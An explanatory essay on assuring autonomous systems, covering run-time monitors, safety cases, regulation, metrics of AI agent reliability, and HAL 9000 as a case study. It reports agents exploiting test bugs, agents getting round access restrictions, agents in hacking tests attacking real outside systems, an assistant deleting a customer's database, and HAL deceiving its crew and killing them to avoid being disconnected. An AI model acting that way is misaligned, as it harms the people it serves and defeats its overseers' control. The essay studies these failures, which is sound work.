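They suggest starting with what examiners require of human pilots to work out what the machine should be able to do. Some of these tests need changing. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and have to reason, but software can store the whole rule book without being able to apply it. Examiners also take a lot for granted. A human pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so no regulation tells pilots to check for this. An autonomous aircraft will take it into account only if someone designs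 it to.

The framework doesn't specify how the aircraft should decide that it has left normal conditions. If it declares an emergency too readily, it may enter a no-fly zone because of a faulty fuel gauge, and if it declares one too late, it may keep following the normal rules until it comes down in a street. Proving that the aircraft ranks a street below a field as a place to land doesn't help with either mistake.

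### Why lists of hazards run out

Fisher and colleagues say that engineers can design a response to every hazard in advance only if they have a finite list of hazards that is complete from the start and does not change during the system's life. Sifakis and Harel think such a list is unrealistic for autonomous machines. They cite a study of driverless cars that identified 176 types of hazard in nine categories. If these can occur together in any combination, engineers would have to consider 15,400 pairs and about 893,000 sets of three.

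The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because many combinations are no worse than their parts, and one general rule, such as not hitting large objects, can deal with many hazards. Sifakis and Harel also support their claim with argument and examples, not by comparing projects that used different methods, but their point about unforeseen hazards still holds.

When engineers cannot predict the hazards a machine will face, they reportedly now tend increasingly to check it while it runs. They still need some analysis beforehand to decide what to check for and what the machine should do when a check fails.

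### How run-time assurance works

In run-time assurance, a complicated system that nobody has fully verified controls the machine most of the time, while a simpler, verified monitor checks its output. If the output would break an essential safety rule, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that can keep the machine safe, perhaps only by stopping it. The monitor returns control to the main system when it detects that the main system has recovered. The F-16's ground-collision system works similarly, with a human pilot in place of the complicated software.

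Consider a driverless car travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) towards a stationary lorry. Its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, has a fault and does not slow down. The car's brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, and they take 0.1 seconds to start working. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the car needs this distance to stop:

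d = vt + v²/2a = (15 × 0.1) + (15² / 10) = 1.5 + 22.5 = 24 metres

A monitor that brakes when the lorry is 24 metres away will stop the car just in time, whatever made the planner fail and whether or not anyone foresaw the fault. Engineers can check the monitor thoroughly because it needs only a few measurements and one formula. In practice they would add about a metre to the 24, in case the planner is accelerating the car when the monitor takes over.

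The guarantee depends on the numbers that go into the formula. If the sensor overstates distances by 10%, the lorry is 21.8 metres away when the reading is 24, and the car will hit it at about 4.7 metres a second (10 miles an hour). If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the car will hit it at 10.6 metres a second (24 miles an hour). The monitor's code contains no error in either case. The monitor also cannot help if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, because the car cannot stop in that distance.

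The monitor also has to act early enough. Fisher and colleagues note that detecting a violation while a machine runs is no use if the violation itself is unacceptable. A monitor that detects collisions would act too late, so engineers have to find an earlier warning sign, which requires a good understanding of how the machine moves. Even short delays matter, since a one-second wait before braking, like the one in Uber's software in the Tempe crash, would add 15 metres to the distance in this example.

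The backup can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

### What a strict monitor costs

Engineers can allow for bad sensors and wet roads by making the monitor brake earlier. The table shows the effect at 15 metres a second.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance reading at which it brakes |
|---|---|
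| Dry road, accurate sensor | 24 m |
| Dry road, sensor that may overstate distances by 10% | 26 m |
| Wet road with half the braking, accurate sensor | 47 m |
| Wet road and a sensor that may overstate distances by 10% | 51 m |

Suppose a van has stopped 40 metres ahead, and the planner is about to change lanes and pass it. The monitor in the first row allows this. The monitor in the last row has already started braking, even on a dry day with a perfect sensor, so the car gets stuck behind the van. The planner is as competent as before, but the stricter monitor leaves it fewer choices. In the terms of the 2013 diagram, the engineers have gained assurance by reducing the car's self-directedness without changing its self-sufficiency.

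This exchange is worthwhile only if the planner is wrong often enough. Engineers add a monitor partly because they cannot tell from testing how often that is, so they will sometimes restrict a planner that did not need it. They could make the monitor less intrusive by enabling it to detect wet roads or recognise a planned lane change. But each addition makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify, and if it became as complicated as the planner, it would need monitoring too.

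### The case for hybrid design

Sifakis and Harel think the best way to build an autonomous machine is to combine traditional engineering with machine learning. Traditional engineering starts from an explicit model of the system and its surroundings, but the world is too complicated for this to work alone. Systems that learn everything from data can handle complicated scenes, but nobody can explain their decisions well enough to rely on them in critical uses. A hybrid would use machine learning for perception and explicit, checkable rules for decisions.

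Sifakis and Harel would also separate decisions by how quickly the machine has to make them. In a car, one part of the software would avoid collisions, another would handle manoeuvres such as overtaking, and another would plan the journey. Engineers could then prove that each part does its job under stated conditions. They cannot prove that a neural network interprets sensor data correctly, so Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", which means proving that the rest of the system is correct on the assumption that the network is.

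Much depends on that "if". They mention an autopilot that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A car that made this mistake would slow down even if its rules were perfect. They also acknowledge that nobody has quite settled what it means for a neural network to be correct, although they expect it to be a statement of probability. A claim such as "it misses one pedestrian in a million" would then have to come from testing, which has statistical limits.

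A system can also fail when each of its parts works correctly. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars that reach a four-way stop and never move, because each obeys the rules and gives way to the others. They conclude that engineers cannot prove how a whole system of autonomous machines will behave, and that simulation and testing remain the only practical ways to assess it. A design with separate levels for different time scales has existed for years, but they know of no one who has applied it fully outside modest demonstrations.

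Waymo's safety record supports a different objection. In 2022 Sifakis and Harel named Waymo among the companies that depended on machine learning from end to end and so could not offer rigorous evidence of safety. Its cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This shows that a company can build a fairly dependable car without first meeting Sifakis and Harel's standard of proof, though hybrids might have done better still. A hybrid's main advantage may be that its makers can show more about its safety before it has driven millions of miles.

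### How to build a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines evidence such as a proof about the planner, brake tests and a few million miles of driving, which would not establish that conclusion without the argument. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for decades, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs for the most advanced AI models continue.

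Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for the UK's defence research laboratory. Their cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They must also justify each step, for example by showing that the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

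Suppose a hospital wants to run a driverless shuttle between its buildings, using the monitor described above. One claim in its safety case might be that the shuttle will not hit a stationary object in its path. This depends on at least three narrower claims:

- The sensor never overstates the distance to an object by more than 10%.
- The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 metres a second every second.
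- The monitor brakes whenever the reading falls to the calculated limit.

Measurements could support the claims about the sensor and the brakes, and a proof could support the one about the monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. Some, such as a record of the shuttle hitting a bollard, contradict the claim directly. Others undermine the evidence without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the engineers tested the brakes only in summer, they don't know whether the brakes work well on ice.

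AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, covers the machine-learning part of a safety case. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a six-stage process that runs alongside the component's development. Engineers define the component's purpose, set its safety requirements, gather data, and then train, verify and deploy the component, returning to earlier stages when they find problems. For the hospital's shuttle, they would have to show that the training data included people in wheelchairs and on crutches, who are common outside a hospital but rare in most collections of street photographs.

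AMLAS covers components that finish learning before use, so it does not fit a shuttle that keeps learning on the road. York has published separate guidance for the whole machine and its surroundings.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of fully automated vehicles. Its main author was the safety engineer Philip Koopman. The standard lists subjects that a safety case has to address, and an independent assessor checks whether the case addresses them adequately. It does not tell engineers how to design a car, which suits a new technology for which nobody yet knows the best design. It also sets no limit on crash rates, so two cars that both meet the standard could have very different crash rates.

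### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into use, and they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had not resolved about 40% of the hazards they identified.

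Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias, missing hazards and insufficient testing among the sources of doubt that a team should look for. They suggest writing a second case to try to show that the system is unsafe. This should help most if the people writing it have nothing to gain from the system's approval, but they may still miss an important hazard.

A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If the hospital's engineers are 95% sure of each of the three claims about the shuttle, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 86% sure that all three are true (0.95³). With 20 such claims, they should be only 36% sure. Real safety cases contain many more claims, though several pieces of evidence may support the same claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating overall confidence is a research topic, and that assessors often just judge whether the remaining doubts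 are significant.

A sound safety case can also go out of date. Topcu and colleagues point out that an assurance argument is useful only in the context for which engineers made it. The hospital's case would no longer apply if the hospital bought a heavier shuttle or extended the route down a steep hill. Remote Agent's developers added code after the 1997 check, so a safety case that cited the check would have needed an update. If software changes every few weeks, its makers need to be able to revise the case just as often.

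### What regulators require

Regulators ask for different evidence in different industries. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that railway authorities require known best practice for safety-critical software, including formal methods, which are mathematical techniques such as model checking. Because these methods are expensive, companies use them only for the most critical functions, such as signalling and braking. The railway rules assume that a control centre or trackside equipment gives a train permission to enter each section of track, so it was unclear at the time how anyone could get approval for a train that made this decision itself.

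Aviation has detailed standards for software, including one on formal methods, but Fisher and colleagues found that these standards said little about autonomy. The US rules for small commercial drones mainly require certification of the pilot. European aviation regulators have started with the easier cases. Chance and colleagues describe guidance from these regulators that covered only machine learning that assists a person. A 2024 update extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with people.

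The European Union's 2022 rules for driverless cars require manufacturers to document how they have analysed and controlled the risks, and require authorities to audit this work and test the vehicle. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details of the required evidence to later rules. In the United States, carmakers have long certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the safety-case standard UL 4600 is voluntary.

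A regulator that receives a safety case also needs staff who can find its weak points. The company that wrote it knows the system far better than they do and decides which tests to report. If the staff check only that the case has every required section, the company can satisfy them even if the car is unsafe.

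## How reliable AI agents are when they work alone

Developers can test an AI agent more easily than a car, because they can give it exactly the same task a hundred times and count how often it succeeds. Most published tests of agents run each task only once and report the share the agent got right. Suppose two agents each score 60% on such a test using a company's invoices. The first always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, which are all in foreign currencies, so the company can give the foreign-currency invoices to a person and trust the agent with the others. The second has a 60% chance of getting each invoice right, so somebody has to check them all.

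### How to measure consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way each time it does a task
- robustness, or whether it still succeeds when the instructions are reworded or its tools misbehave
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail
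- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does

This is broader than the usual engineering definition of reliability, which applies only under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet state those conditions for an agent that may encounter any web page or request. People also disagree about what counts as a failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result in a forbidden way. Rabanser and colleagues offer their measures for developers to use while engineers work on these problems.

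Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs at a task has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36, on that task.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Occasional failures matter a great deal to someone who uses an agent every day, so a score of 0.36 can be fair even for an agent that usually succeeds. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

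Five runs are also too few to measure consistency accurately. In a third of such tests, the agent with an 80% chance of success would succeed every time and score 1. Its average score across all such tests would be 0.49, so it would look more consistent than it is.

An agent that always fails also scores 1. This makes sense for a measure of consistency, but it means a better agent can get a lower score. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero.

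### Two years of progress

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

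Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. Another AI model checked the τ-bench conversations for rule violations, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

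The models became substantially more accurate over the 24 months, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the cost of the same task varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The consistency formula may also explain some of the difference, because a small model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it.

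Most models still worked well when tools failed or formats changed, but changes in wording affected them more. For example, an agent might book the right flight when a customer asks to leave "Friday morning" but the wrong one when the customer writes "Friday AM".

Calibration and rule-following improved most. A well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. Calibration does not always help a user decide what to check, however. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which tasks it got wrong. Agents generally got better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones on τ-bench. They did not noticeably improve at this on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

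Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly leave safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. The small rise in the overall score therefore leaves out the improvement in safety, which was one of the biggest.

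The study covers a narrow range of work. Each model's record on τ-bench consists of 130 ordinary runs, and the researchers used only one program per benchmark to connect the models to their tools. A different program might have made the same models more or less consistent.

### Would more capable agents solve the problem?

Some people would say that reliability needs no separate study, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time.

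Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Until agents are nearly perfect, two with the same success rate can still differ greatly in how often they fail on a task they have done before.

The study's newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It omits the models that would test the objection best, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in the second half of 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested both on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs, and its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was 47%. For Claude Opus 5, that chance was 48%. The older GPT-5.2, which Rabanser and colleagues did include, succeeded in 46% of its runs, but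 its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was only 12%.

GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent than GPT-5.2. Its 58% success rate is 12 percentage points higher, but it is four times as likely to complete a task 20 times in a row. If it had the same 58% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 sets of 20 attempts, so its successes must come mostly from tasks that it almost always gets right.

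These results weaken the case that reliability has stopped improving, although they come from a different benchmark and so cannot be treated as a direct continuation of the earlier trend. They also show that a capable model is not necessarily consistent. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but had only an 18% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

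The newest models still often fail at long professional tasks. The best agent on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 such tasks, passes 45.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed at least once on each of the other questions, and an analyst who relied on it would need to know which ones those were.

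### What a time horizon measures

METR measures how an agent's success depends on the length of a task, meaning the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimates their times, and has the agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

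A horizon of five hours means that a skilled person would need five hours to do the task. The agent may finish much sooner, and the horizon does not mean that its owners can safely leave it alone for five hours.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If its risk of failure were the same in every minute of every task, its chance of completing a task of t minutes would be exp(−λt), as for a machine with a constant failure rate. The two horizons would then satisfy

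exp(−λt₅₀) = 0.5 and exp(−λt₈₀) = 0.8

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

Since 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, the 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes, more than three times as long as METR measured. Other models show a similar gap. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's results for GPT-5 on the original tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the results on METR's newer set.

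| Model and set of tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2, newer | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min |

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the length of task the model could complete 50% of the time more than doubled, but the length it could complete 80% of the time rose by less than half. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would therefore see much less progress than they would expect from the better-known 50% figures.

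The measurements are very uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced the newer set, it raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon nearly doubled when the tasks changed, although the model was the same. The 95% confidence interval for that horizon on the newer tasks is 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict.

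### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The gap could mean that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, as Ord concluded in 2026, or only that METR's tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If the risk is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a 30-minute task as often as in one attempt at an equally difficult 60-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If the risk is highest at the start, the two short runs include two risky starts, so two successes at 30 minutes should be as rare as one success on a task of more than an hour.

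In METR's data on the original tasks, Zhao found that all five leading models were as likely to succeed at both of two tasks of a given length as at one task less than twice as long. This is evidence against the risk of failure falling as a task goes on, but it assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is similar at every length. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

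Zhao leaves open whether the risk rises during a task, because the results could also mean that the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that supports this possibility. When an agent repeated one of METR's tasks, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent.

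A 50% horizon of five hours may therefore mean that the agent can nearly always do about half of such tasks and hardly ever do the rest. An office manager with a five-hour task would learn more from seeing how the agent does on similar work than from assuming a 50% chance of success. The agent's own confidence could also help, but only if it is higher for tasks the agent can do than for tasks it can't. Rabanser and colleagues found that telling the two apart was among the abilities that had improved least.

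### Newer measurements and real work

By 2026 the best agents were completing some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to judge their limits. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

Cheating also makes agents' abilities harder to measure. In June METR (2026) reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Counting these runs as successes credits the agent with work it did not do, while counting them as failures may underestimate an agent that could have done the work honestly.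 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the abilities METR tracks were still becoming harder to measure.

Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that a program can score all of the tasks automatically, none involve other agents, and few penalise a single mistake heavily. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often try again, but in real work a customer may never get the file back.

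*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, presents results that OpenAI published from its own researchers' work.

| Time a person would need | Tasks agents completed alone, March 2026 | Latest figure, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

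Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. The gap is large. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in early 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks that autumn. But OpenAI's employees choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If employees now hand over harder work, OpenAI's figures understate the improvement. The figures are therefore less useful than METR's chart for measuring how fast agents are improving, though they better indicate how often an agent will finish a real assignment at OpenAI.

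### Failing at a task and exceeding one's authority

Obeying its restrictions does not guarantee that an agent will succeed, and breaking them can help it do so. Air Canada's chatbot was allowed to answer questions about discounts for bereaved travellers, but it wrongly told a customer that he could claim one after his trip, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. By contrast, an assistant made by the software company Replit disobeyed its instructions by deleting a customer's working database. Rabanser and colleagues describe both cases.

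In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) distinguish faults in an agent's components and in the way it checks its work from failures of conduct, such as acting without permission. They also cite experiments in which agents delegated work to other agents. In some arrangements, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks, so a company that tracked only completed tasks would have thought its system was improving.

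More capable agents may be especially prone to getting around access restrictions. If a weak agent cannot open a locked folder, it fails and reports the problem. A stronger one may find another way in and complete the task, which is a worse outcome than failing, and its owner may not realise what it did until someone reads the log.

Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would for a junior employee, but to restrict its access as if it were untrusted. For example, a payments agent might be instructed to keep transfers under £500, while the bank's system refuses any larger transfer. The limit then holds even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

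### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several agents went beyond their authority during tests of their hacking skills and reached real systems outside the tests. In July agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

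Pan and colleagues note that the developers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards for tests of this kind and had asked the agents to attack something. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets will exceed its authority. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports because the reports rarely show how many runs had no problems. The incidents do show that such failures can happen outside a simulation. They also show that the people who ran the tests oversaw the agents poorly, believing that the agents could not reach anything real.

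After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This suggests a real improvement in situations like the one OpenAI had already studied, but it is weaker evidence of improvement in other situations. How much a score of zero shows also depends on the number of cases. By the 3/n rule, 100 cases without a violation would still be compatible with a true violation rate of 3%.

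The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release over safety concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Evidence that one version respects its limits may therefore not apply to its successor, just as a driverless car's mileage may not apply to new software. The tests did at least reveal the problem before the public could use the model.

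OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The launch results reported by IBTimes UK cover the quality and cost of its work, not whether it stays within its authority more reliably than GPT-6.1 did.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the incidents by calling for a voluntary slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

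### Long tasks with little supervision

Agents have also completed long, useful tasks with little human oversight. In July 2026, for instance, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system while keeping its behaviour the same.

Porting software suits agents unusually well because the original program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both programs on the same input and correct any differences in the results, so it can catch many of the errors that would otherwise compound over a long task. It can also work on a copy of the code, which people can throw away if the result is bad. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has no original to compare its work with, and it cannot take back an offer the supplier has accepted.

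One successful project does not establish a success rate, because developers are more likely to publicise a port that worked than one they abandoned. It does show that a task's length is a poor measure of its difficulty for an agent, which fits the evidence from METR's repeated runs.

At OpenAI, light supervision has become routine. According to the iXBT report, by October 2026 agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four at once, which is too much work for anyone to follow step by step. But the researchers still supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, and most thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to work on. This way of working can be productive even if agents fail more than half of the longer tasks, because a researcher can discard a failed experiment and try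 again, while a mistake in a bank transfer is harder to undo.

### Should required reliability rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent be required to be more reliable the more autonomously it works. When a programmer reviews an agent's code before anyone uses it, an inconsistent suggestion may only waste her time. When an agent answers customers or changes a database by itself, each failure has an immediate effect. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

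Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 200 claims a day and gets 90% right. If a clerk reviews its work and catches 80% of the errors, four of the 20 wrong decisions reach customers. To do as well without the clerk, the agent would have to get 98% right. If the clerk is busy and catches only 30%, 14 wrong decisions reach customers, and an agent that got 93% right would do as well without her. The insurer should therefore base the accuracy it requires before removing the clerk on how well she checks, and human review often works less well than its designers expect.

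The insurer would also need a much larger test than most benchmarks provide. An agent that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets at least 98% of claims right, the insurer would need to see it process about 150 claims without an error. To show 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. Tests of this size are practical for short software tasks, unlike the billions of miles or hours of testing that some cars and aircraft would require. They are much harder to run for tasks that take a day each or have no agreed right answer.

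*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that banks and similar firms set minimum results for each measure before testing, and run more tests where mistakes would do more harm. Fixing the minimum in advance stops a company from lowering it after a disappointing result. The measures are also kept separate, so that speed or consistency cannot make up for unauthorised payments.

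How trustworthy an agent must be should depend on more than its autonomy. Sifakis's rule that more critical tasks need more trustworthy machines also applies to supervised agents, such as one that drafts prescriptions for a tired doctor to sign. If an agent can act outside its task, its owner also has to consider everything it can access, because the worst failure may be unrelated to that task.

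## HAL 9000 and Asimov's robots in arguments about reliability

Writers imagined machines that exceed their authority long before anyone could build one. People who argue about autonomous machines still often mention HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the robots in Isaac Asimov's short stories. Engineers and philosophers have also used these examples to explain how real machines might fail and who would be to blame.

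### What HAL does

HAL runs almost every system on *Discovery*, a ship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL knows the real purpose of the mission, which officials have kept from Bowman and Poole. According to Filmsite's *2001*, HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer in its series has ever made a mistake and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error".

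HAL later reports that the AE-35 unit, a part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman replaces the unit and tests the old one, but finds nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission controllers then report that an identical computer on Earth, using the same data, has concluded that HAL is mistaken. HAL blames the disagreement on human error.

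Bowman and Poole talk in a soundproof pod and agree to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working. HAL watches through a window and reads their lips. When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL kills him. While Bowman is outside recovering him, HAL turns off the life support of the three hibernating astronauts and then refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one.

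The record of the 9000 series is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose 20 of these computers had each run for nine years without an error. By the 3/n rule, they would make fewer than about one error in 526,000 hours, which still allows up to a 1.2% risk of an error on a nine-month voyage. They may also have earned their record in easier conditions than HAL's mission. Perhaps none of them had to keep a secret from its colleagues, and Bowman remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever disconnected one.

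Bowman takes HAL's offer to test its own prediction as a sign of integrity. Poole replies that the offer would be a sign of integrity if HAL knew it was wrong. The same objection applies to any machine that reports its own confidence. Israelsen and Ahmed named their survey after HAL's promise to Bowman that everything will be all right. They use the term "assurance" for anything in a machine's behaviour that raises or lowers a user's trust. HAL makes its promise after killing four people, which shows that an assurance can be calm and fluent but still worthless.

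### Three explanations of the failure

Kubrick never explains in the film why HAL fails. HAL's first report, that a unit would fail, may have been right, mistaken, or a lie to cut the ship off from Earth, and nobody finishes the test that would settle it. Idyllopus Press observes that once HAL has killed Poole, the audience stops caring whether the unit would have failed. The killings are a failure in any case, since HAL's duties include looking after the hibernating astronauts.

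One explanation for HAL's behavior is a damaged component. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests a blown fuse, a loose connector or a microchip disturbed by cosmic rays.

In a 1969 interview quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, Kubrick gave a different explanation. He said that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". An engineer would call this a design error, because HAL's makers built a computer that could find faults in everything on the ship except its own reasoning.

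Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, blamed HAL's orders. In his sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator finds that HAL's basic instructions were to process information accurately and hide nothing, but officials had ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission. If the crew were dead, HAL would have nobody to deceive and could obey both sets of instructions. Clarke's 1968 novel already describes a conflict between truth and "concealment of truth", in a passage Dennett quotes, although people often treat this explanation as a later invention.

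The table places each explanation in the scheme of fault, error and failure. In every row, the failure is that HAL kills people it should protect.

| Explanation | Fault | Error | Would identical copies have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged component | A broken part | A wrong value in HAL's memory | Yes, if healthy copies could overrule HAL |
| Design error | A program that never considers that it may be wrong | HAL's conclusion that the mistake must be human | No, because every copy has the same program |
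| Conflicting orders | Instructions that HAL cannot obey together | A plan that satisfies them by killing the crew | No, if every copy has the same orders |

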